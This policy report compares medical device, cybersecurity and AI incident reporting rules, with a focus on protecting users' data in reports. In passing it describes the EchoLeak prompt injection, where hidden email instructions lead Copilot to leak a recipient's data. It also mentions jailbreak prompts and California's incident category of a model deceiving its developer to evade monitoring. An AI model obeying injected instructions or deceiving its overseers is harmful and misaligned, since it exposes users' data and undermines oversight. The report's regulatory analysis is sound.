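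*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of regulators' databases for AI devices. The amount and depth of information varied by regulator, manufacturer and device. No code marked a device as AI, so researchers had to screen entries by hand, and automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough to replace them. EUDAMED's incident module was still awaiting deployment at the time of the search. In the meantime, manufacturers report incidents to national authorities.

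The European approach protects patients better, because a notice about a product needn't describe anyone. But under it, outsiders can't easily check whether a regulator overlooked a pattern, and American experience suggests they sometimes need to.

### Where device reporting fails

The FDA warns that device reports can't show how often a product causes harm, and neither can raw counts of AI incidents. Many of the reports are unverified, and many events never reach the agency, in part because hospitals don't record them. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* puts the share of patient harms that hospital incident systems captured in 2008 at about 14%, counting harms of every kind, not only those involving devices. If staff don't record a harm in their own hospital's system, they are unlikely to report it to a manufacturer.

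Reports also arrive late. Researchers writing in *The BMJ* examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and could confirm that 71% were on time, as MedTech Dive reported. Another 9.1% came more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

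For about two decades, the FDA itself kept many device reports out of MAUDE, its public database. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it used its Part 803 power to exempt companies from the ordinary reporting rules and let them send a spreadsheet every quarter instead of a report on each event. KFF Health News obtained records for *Hidden Harm* showing that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for problems with an instrument could have found a handful of entries and concluded that it was safe.

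An FDA spokeswoman defended the summary reporting programme to KFF Health News as a more efficient way to review events. But the agency closed it in 2019 and released millions of reports dating back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. A separate programme from 2018 still lets manufacturers send quarterly summaries of certain malfunctions, but these go into the public file.

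*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer study in *The BMJ*, which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports the researchers examined, 57% described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem" and 38% listed "insufficient information" as the device problem. Eleven percent were wrongly marked as covering a single event, so anyone counting reports would have missed nearly 12,000 events.

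Patient privacy explains almost none of the delay or secrecy. Removing names doesn't make reports late, and the FDA kept the spreadsheets from the public for efficiency. The FDA had published reports without patients' names for years, so a regulator can't use patient privacy to justify publishing nothing. The hidden reports reached the right authority, but doctors who used the devices couldn't look them up. Confidential reporting of AI incidents could likewise keep information from the people who use the systems.

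### Reports on AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues studied how well this system works for AI by matching 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. They found that important fields were empty more often than in device reports generally.

| Field | Missing for AI-enabled devices | Missing for all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
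| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's counts (610 of 943) give 65%, but that is still well above 43%. The researchers used public files, so the FDA may hold details they couldn't see. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, so the percentages largely reflect the habits of a few companies.

One of those companies, DarioHealth, sells a blood glucose monitor that people use at home with a phone app. The company often had trouble finding out what had happened. In one report it wrote that the user "refused to troubleshoot", and in another that the user had not responded to several attempts at contact. Some complaints turned out to be caused by user error, including one in which someone had used expired test strips.

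The labels could mislead as well. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both concerned DarioHealth's monitor, and neither gave any reason to think the monitor was involved. The HeartFlow case counts as an injury although an analyst caused the error. A researcher who counted labels without reading the narratives would misread these cases. The only two reports on a system for monitoring patients' heart rates were labelled malfunctions, but in each the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. This is a good argument for keeping the narratives public, even though they are the hardest part to redact.

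Some failures can't appear in any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No individual result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error shows only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes. They propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it, and check whether the model treats similar patients alike. Chatbot providers could send a regulator similar reports without including any conversations. The EU's trend reports already serve part of this purpose for devices.

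### Which chatbots are medical devices

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. Regulators infer that intention largely from how the company labels and promotes the product. A chatbot sold to treat depression or calculate insulin doses would normally qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their medication normally would not, unless the company offers it for that purpose. Congress has also excluded some software, including general wellness tools unrelated to disease and some tools that support health professionals who can check the reasons for a recommendation. The exclusion for professional tools doesn't cover software that advises patients. EU law likewise depends on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

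This leaves out the nurse who stopped taking her medicine, if she used an ordinary chatbot. Neither her hospital nor the chatbot's provider would have to report it under Part 803. If a medical app and a general chatbot gave two people the same bad advice, only the case involving the app would have to be reported to the FDA.

Even if her chatbot were a device, her hospital stay alone wouldn't make the incident reportable. Under Part 803, a "serious injury" must be life-threatening, cause permanent impairment or damage, or require treatment to prevent such impairment or damage, so a frightening night under observation might not qualify.

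### How far the comparison holds

Device reports are easier to separate from patients because they usually contain facts about the patient rather than the patient's own words. HeartFlow's finding did not depend on anything the patient had said, whereas the explanation of a chatbot's failure may depend on the user's phrasing. Form 3500A also puts the patient's age and identifier in separate fields, where a redactor knows to look. In a transcript, a nurse might mention their job in the middle of a question about side effects.

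Like AI providers, medical device companies mostly report on themselves. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, as RAPS notes. This narrows the other apparent difference between the two fields, which is that clinicians stand between the patient and the device company, while an AI provider holds the record of its own failure.

Hospitals still provide a check on manufacturers. A hospital can keep a faulty pump and have someone else examine it. Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly list of all the reports they made, including those that went only to manufacturers. The FDA can compare this list with what a company submitted to find reports the company never passed on, but nobody outside an AI provider has an equivalent list.

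DarioHealth's monitor is probably the device most comparable to a chatbot, because people use it at home with no clinician present. The company's reports lacked detail partly because it relied on customers to explain what had happened. A chatbot provider has much less need to ask users, because it normally already has a record of the conversation. Its reports could therefore be far more complete, but could also reveal far more about the user. US health privacy law would seldom prevent this, because it mainly applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. A chatbot company that deals directly with the public is usually none of these.

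## How cybersecurity discloses a flaw without publishing the victims' data

Reports of software flaws often involve no victim, unlike medical device reports, which usually start with a patient whose identifying details the FDA has to remove. A researcher can find a flaw by studying the program before any attacker has used it, and can describe it fully without mentioning a customer. Even after a theft, a hospital can announce that it lost 40,000 medical records without publishing any of them.

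Three separate practices let cybersecurity disclose a flaw without publishing the victims' data. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) before telling the public. In breach notification, an organisation that has lost control of personal data tells an authority and sometimes the people the data describes. In threat sharing, organisations share technical signs of an attack so that others can block it.

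### Telling the vendor first

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. According to its public FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), the team sends the vendor a detailed technical description and allows 90 days for a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. The team can give a vendor that is nearly ready 14 more days, but it allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

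Researchers usually wait 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor before they publish it, but no law sets that period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days.

For more than a decade before Google's researchers set a deadline, they let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The record since then looks much better. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. The team published the other 60 with no patch available. It's hard to say how much of the improvement the deadline caused, because there was no comparison group and a report from Google is difficult to ignore. Project Zero says some vendors prioritized its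 reports over those without a deadline.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but Project Zero argues that the help is limited. A typical report covers only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. Project Zero also points out that attackers often discover the same flaws independently, so keeping them secret doesn't keep users safe.

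In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) explained that a fix to a component, such as a chip driver, can take a long time to reach the products that contain it. According to Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw reported in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anyone can see that Apple has a flaw to fix and how long it has, but the entry gives attackers almost no information they could use.

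CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number people can use as a common name, with a short description and the affected products. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in AI systems that fit it well, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could send someone an email with hidden instructions, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant might follow them and leak the recipient's data. The catalogue describes this flaw without including anybody's email.

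### Telling the people whose data leaked

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the organisation takes longer than 72 hours, it must explain why, and if it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send them in stages.

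The report must cover:

- the nature of the breach, including where possible the categories and approximate numbers of people and records;
- a contact person;
- the likely consequences;
- what the organisation has done or plans to do about it.

A clinic could therefore report that someone used an employee's stolen password to access the names, diagnoses and prescriptions of about 3,000 patients. The authority can judge from this how serious the breach is and whether the response is adequate, and it would learn very little more by reading the prescriptions themselves.

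Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people affected, in plain language, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It need not do so if the data was unreadable to whoever obtained it, for example because it was encrypted, or if later action has removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the organisation must make a public announcement or inform people in an equally effective way. If the organisation wrongly decides not to notify people, the authority can order it to.

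Patients can act on such a notice by changing a password or watching for fraud. Their need to know differs from the public's, and the GDPR treats it separately. A breach can be serious enough to report to the authority without requiring notice to each patient.

### The March 2023 ChatGPT leak

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. A few posted screenshots on social media. OpenAI took the service offline and, four days later, explained the cause.

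ChatGPT's servers used an open-source program to fetch stored user information quickly. If a request was interrupted at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in a queue and could go to the next person who made a request. A change OpenAI made to its servers early that morning made interrupted requests much more common. In some cases a user might also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation.

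While investigating, OpenAI found that the same bug might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. It listed the kinds of data involved: names, email and payment addresses, the last four digits of card numbers, and card expiry dates. It said it had contacted the affected subscribers.

Engineers elsewhere could use this account to check whether their own systems had the same bug. OpenAI could explain the failure without publishing any chat titles, because the bug didn't depend on what the titles said. The titles that became public came from users' screenshots.

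### Passing on the signs of an attack

A company under attack can warn others by sending them the address of the attacker's server, a digital fingerprint of the malicious file or the subject line of a fake email. Security staff call these details "indicators". The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share them by protecting those that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing.

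One of those rules requires a company to remove certain personal information before sharing an indicator. The company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, or to identify one, unless it is directly related to the threat. It can review the indicator itself or use software to remove the information.

Suppose criminals email fake invoices to a bank's staff. Under US government guidance on the Act, the sender's address, the malicious link and the attachment are related to the threat, but the recipients' names and addresses typically are not, so the bank should leave them out of what it shares. Other banks can then block the email without learning who received it.

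This works because the details that are useful to others are mostly about the attacker rather than the victim. But the words "that it knows" weaken the rule, because a reviewer who deletes names and email addresses might leave in "a nurse in her thirties with twins" without realising that it identifies somebody.

Congress has been extending the law for short periods. It has lapsed several times in the past two years and will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend it again. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law contains both the privacy rule and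 the protection from lawsuits, so they expire together, but both continue to apply to information that companies shared before the expiry.

Removing personal details doesn't control where the remaining information goes next. Security teams handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
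|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. The protocol is a convention with no legal force of its own. A company that ignores a label may stop receiving warnings, which matters a good deal to a security team but wouldn't compensate a person whose medical history had leaked.

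### Fixed categories instead of a story

To count incidents, security teams also need everyone to describe them the same way. The telecoms company Verizon developed VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which breaks an incident down into who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. Most answers come from fixed lists. A hospital breach might be recorded as "external actor; hacking with stolen credentials; database server; loss of confidentiality; medical data; 40,000 records".

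Someone writing a narrative has to decide what to leave out, and tends to include details that make the story easier to follow. A list of fixed options has no place for a detail like the twins. It is also much easier to check before publication, because a reviewer knows every value that can appear. VERIS also has a free-text summary field, so this protection depends on people omitting the summary from the published version or writing it carefully.

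Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories for reports on AI agents and give VERIS as an example. A rare combination of answers can still identify an incident.

A form with six questions and five possible answers to each allows 15,625 combinations of answers. If 3,000 incidents were spread evenly at random among them, about 83% would have a combination that no other incident shared. Real incidents cluster, so fewer would be unique, but the unusual cases would still stand out.

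One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts so that readers can't confidently tell whether any particular incident is among them. If the noise is typically about two in either direction, a count of 400 is still useful, but a count of one might appear as three or zero. The method protects the person in a rare incident partly by making the incident hard to see, so it works for a yearly summary but not for spotting the first sign of a new fault.

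The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has moved further towards fixed categories. Its new reporting form, announced on 9 November 2026, has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking and insider incidents, and uses terms from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK to describe the attacker's behaviour. CISA hopes this will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

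### The newest reporting laws

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

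Under Article 14, these reports must describe the product, the nature of the flaw or incident, its severity and impact, what is known about the attacker or the cause, and the remedies, but they need not include victims' data.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform that manufacturers use to file reports. According to its *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The national teams pass some of the information to the authorities that enforce product rules.

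The Act allows delays only for cybersecurity reasons and only for as long as strictly necessary. A national team that holds a report back must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the report. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns only general facts about the product and the attack, and that someone has raised security grounds. If a flaw has no fix yet, officials may share information about it only with people who need to know.

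Users don't have to wait for this process to finish. The manufacturer must tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do. If it is slow, the national team may tell them instead. After consulting the manufacturer, the team can also inform the public about an incident or require the manufacturer to do so. These duties are less than three months old, so it is too early to know how well companies comply or how often officials use the power to delay.

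The nurse's case would almost certainly fall outside the Act even if her chatbot counted as a covered product. An incident is "severe" only if it threatens the protection of important data or functions, or involves malicious code, and bad advice about tablets does neither. Separate rules for AI incidents cover some of the harms that security law leaves out.

In the United States, the equivalent duty for critical infrastructure is not yet in force. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), companies in sectors such as energy and water would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November,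 as Mascellino reported. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though it encourages others to report voluntarily and can protect what they send from public disclosure.

### Where a conversation differs from a software flaw

An AI failure can be explained without the user's text, as OpenAI explained its 2023 leak, if the failure would have been the same with somebody else's text. That is true of the leak, and it would be true of an outage or a stolen password. It isn't true of the nurse's case, because some of her words are part of the fault, so an explanation can't leave them out the way a bank leaves out the recipients of a fake email.

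An AI safety incident may also have no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues note that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious outsider who exploits a system and harms its operator, whereas AI safety is about protecting outsiders from the system itself. Much of what security teams share is information about the attacker. If a chatbot gives bad advice to someone who asked an honest question, there is no attacker's server or malicious file to share.

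Repairs to AI models are also less definite than repairs to software. A software vendor can usually correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works. An AI provider may retrain a model and find that the bad answer has become rarer but hasn't disappeared. Applying a 90-day deadline would first require agreement on what counts as a fix. One possible standard is no dangerous answers in 3,000 replays, but that would cover only the conversations in the test.

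A chatbot is in one respect easier to fix than installed software, because the provider can change the model on its own servers for everyone at once. There is therefore little need for the 30 days Project Zero gives users to install a patch. This doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

Some failures won't fit any category. Suppose a chatbot remembered that the nurse had once called her doctor careless, and brought this up weeks later to support stopping her medicine. A form might record this only as a "memory error". Designers usually base categories on past incidents, so a new kind of failure is likely to end up under "other".

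### What AI incident reporting can borrow

Delay makes sense for AI failures that people can trigger on purpose, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, because publishing the prompt before the provider has responded would help others misuse it. But nobody is waiting to exploit bad advice about tablets, and other patients may be receiving the same advice, so the warning should go out at once. Only the details should wait while someone checks the cause and removes what identifies the nurse.

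The deadline is also worth copying, with one change. Project Zero puts pressure on vendors by threatening to publish technical details. A regulator can't threaten an AI provider with publishing the transcript, because that would punish the nurse for the provider's delay. Project Zero's argument that early publication does little harm doesn't apply to the transcript, because a reader who recognises the nurse needs no technical skill to harm her. The regulator could instead publish an entry like the one for Apple, with the provider, the product, the date of the report and the date by which an explanation is due. If the provider missed that date, the regulator could mark the entry as overdue, as Project Zero does with its "Deadline-Exceeded" label.

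The cybersecurity practice of notifying affected people also suits AI incidents. Bad advice isn't normally a data breach under the GDPR, so Article 34 wouldn't require anyone to contact the nurse, but the reasons for the rule apply to her. She may still be following the advice, and she may want to know that investigators are reading her conversation. Other users may have received the same answer, and the provider may be able to find them, though only by searching many more private conversations. An automated search that shows staff only the likely matches would limit that intrusion. The notice should say as little as possible about the conversation, because a partner or an employer might see it first.

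Fixed categories suit counts and short public entries, provided the form has an "other" option and someone with access to the full record reads the cases filed under it. If nobody reads them, the failures that most need an explanation will stay hidden.

Limits on onward sharing probably need the most adaptation. Under the Traffic Light Protocol the sender chooses the label. For an AI incident the sender would usually be the provider, which might mark a whole report RED because it was embarrassing. Separate labels would make this harder, with RED for the transcript and CLEAR for the finding that the model ignored what the user had said about her treatment. The transcript's label would also need to be legally enforceable, because the nurse, unlike a security team, can't respond to a leak by refusing to share next time.

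## What AI incident rules require and what they say about user data

Neither medical device law nor cybersecurity law would cover the case of the nurse who stopped taking her medicine, so whether anyone has to report it depends on the rules written for AI, which are new. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI systems as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, and California has a separate law on companion chatbots. The EU has two reporting duties, one for AI in sensitive uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

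None of these European and American rules expressly requires a transcript. Only the companion chatbot law forbids companies from including users' personal information in their reports. The others mostly let companies decide how much of a conversation to include.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened (European Commission, *Article 73*). When the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act itself, providers report to the Office instead.

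Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses don't have to be reported. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for an infrastructure failure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

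The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. This rule is useful for chatbots because a provider that replaces a model may be unable to reproduce the old model's failure.

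The draft guidance defines harm to health broadly, including psychological illness serious enough to interfere with daily life and conditions that require hospitalisation. The nurse's hospital stay could therefore count, although it might not have met the FDA's threshold. The harm can also be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

The guidance excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", whereas under the FDA's rules a device can "contribute" to an injury even if the user made the mistake. Somebody has to read what the nurse wrote to tell whether she used the chatbot in an unexpected way. The provider has the transcript, so it makes the first judgement about whether it has to report the incident.

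Her case would probably fail an earlier test anyway, because an ordinary chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. If a chatbot is legally a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and injuries to patients are reported through the medical device system.

The Commission published drafts of the guidance and a reporting form on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance. In its notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it invited comments until 7 November and said Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendment then postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, to December 2027 and August 2028. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before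 those dates.

### User data in the EU form and Article 78

The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), closely resembles a form for medical devices. It has boxes for a "manufacturer awareness date" and for serial and lot numbers, which are of no use for a chatbot. There is a box for the software version but none for the model's settings, the tools it used or the messages it received. The provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause in one free-text box. Elsewhere, the provider estimates how many users the incident affected, explains its response and, in the final report, gives the root cause.

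The form has no instructions on whether to include or remove the user's words. A provider could complete it by pasting in the nurse's whole conversation, which would reveal far more than the authority needs, or by writing "the system gave inaccurate health information", which would explain almost nothing.

The form also has fields for the first name, last name, email, phone number and street address of the "initial reporter". If the nurse had complained to the provider herself, her home address could appear a page away from an account of her illness. The FDA's form accepts a code in place of a patient's name. General data protection law still applies in Europe, so the provider shouldn't send more personal data than the report needs, but it would be easy to add a reminder of this to the form.

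Article 78 sets the confidentiality terms for anything an authority receives. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, officials must protect, in particular, trade secrets and other intellectual property, the effectiveness of inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The list doesn't mention personal data, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about companies and states. Users still have some protection, because the words "in particular" mean that the list is incomplete, and the GDPR protects personal data separately.

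The second paragraph of Article 78 probably protects users more. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers, so an official would have trouble justifying a request for three years of the nurse's chats to explain one answer. Authorities must also keep the data secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. But an authority that deletes its copy when it closes a case can't review the data again, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its own test incidents before reversing its July 2026 account of them.

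The draft guidance lists transparency and public trust among the aims of incident reporting, but neither Article 73 nor Article 78 requires anyone to publish a report. Authorities can still issue warnings, since Article 78 does not affect that power. A journalist could also request a report from the Commission under the EU's general law on access to documents, which lets the Commission refuse in order to protect privacy or commercial interests.

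### The largest general-purpose models in the EU

The EU's other reporting duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could spread through society. If one of these models is involved in a serious incident, its provider must tell the AI Office what it knows "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign, does both. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

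Commitment 9 of the Code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. It also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

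The Code comes closer to requiring a transcript than any of the other rules. Its list of contents includes the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events, a description of the material that shows how the model was involved, and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model's outputs and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used". If the nurse's messages helped produce the bad advice, they are inputs, but it's unclear from the wording whether the company must quote them or can summarise them. The root cause analysis isn't part of the first report, so the AI Office might not learn about the inputs for weeks or months.

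Companies may redact the contents "to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law". This must include data protection law, although the Code doesn't name it, and each company has to work out how much that law requires it to remove. A cautious lawyer might delete both the nurse's job and the length of her treatment because they are details about her. Her job may be irrelevant to the failure, but the length of her treatment is the fact the model ignored.

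The Code covers near misses more fully than Article 73 does. A report must include any patterns the company has found that are connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and police reports, and tell users how to report incidents. They must keep their documentation for at least five years.

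The Commission published a separate form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, the form covers the same information as the Code, and filing it isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The firm said one would expect a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

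The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on new models where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The measure on publication doesn't mention incident reports.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the law defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing power. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

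The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), steals them or alters them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

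A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve particular conduct, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

A report must include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A whole report could fit in one paragraph. The list does not include a transcript or any instructions for handling personal information. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel.

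These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a newspaper can't obtain one through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, a list that doesn't include user privacy.

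From January 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests or that another law prohibits it from releasing. The law doesn't specify whether "anonymized" refers to the people involved, the companies or both. Aggregation may not work well, because the threshold is so high that a year might bring only one or two incidents, and a summary of a single incident can't be informative without describing that incident.

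New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor inside the company might notice an incident that the company never reported.

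Arnold and Llerena criticize all three laws. They argue that if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it couldn't have read in the news. They also object that the fourth category applies only if a company shows deception or a higher catastrophic risk, because incident reports are supposed to supply the evidence for such judgements. They would require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure. That would bring in far more incidents, though mostly from inside companies.

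### Companion chatbots and the OECD form

California's SB 243 is the only American law discussed here that was written with the individual chatbot user in mind. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

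From July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describes the operator's protocols. It may contain nothing else, and the law specifically excludes "any identifiers or personal information about users". The Office publishes the data on its website.

This is the clearest privacy rule, and it leads to the least informative reports. A count of referrals shows how often the safeguard worked, but not how often it failed. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first company's chatbot recognises 900 of them and shows them a helpline, and the second company's recognises 300. The companies will publish figures of 900 and 300, and a reader could easily conclude that the second company has fewer users in danger. Having clinicians grade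 a sample of conversations in confidence would correct that mistake. An estimate of the cases each chatbot missed would also correct it, without identifying anybody.

The OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset and colleagues describe, offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. They cover things such as the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. The framework isn't a law, has no deadline or penalties, and leaves confidentiality to whoever adopts it. The criteria include a description of the event but not a transcript.

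The OECD's influence is mostly indirect. The Commission's draft guidance aims to align with the OECD wherever possible, and the two definitions of a serious incident are nearly the same. They differ over fundamental rights, where the OECD requires a violation to be serious. The AI Act doesn't include that word, but the draft guidance sets a similar limit by counting only infringements that interfere with rights significantly and "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes women would qualify, but a chatbot revealing one user's private information to a stranger probably wouldn't.

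### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Required contents | Confidentiality and user data | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or other serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days; national authority or AI Office | Description, cause and remedy, on the draft form | Article 78 protects business secrets and security; officials may request only necessary data; nothing on transcripts | Warnings, if an authority issues them |
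| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code; AI Office | Harm, chain of events, root cause, "inputs used" | Article 78 applies; company redacts what other EU law requires | No duty to publish incident reports |
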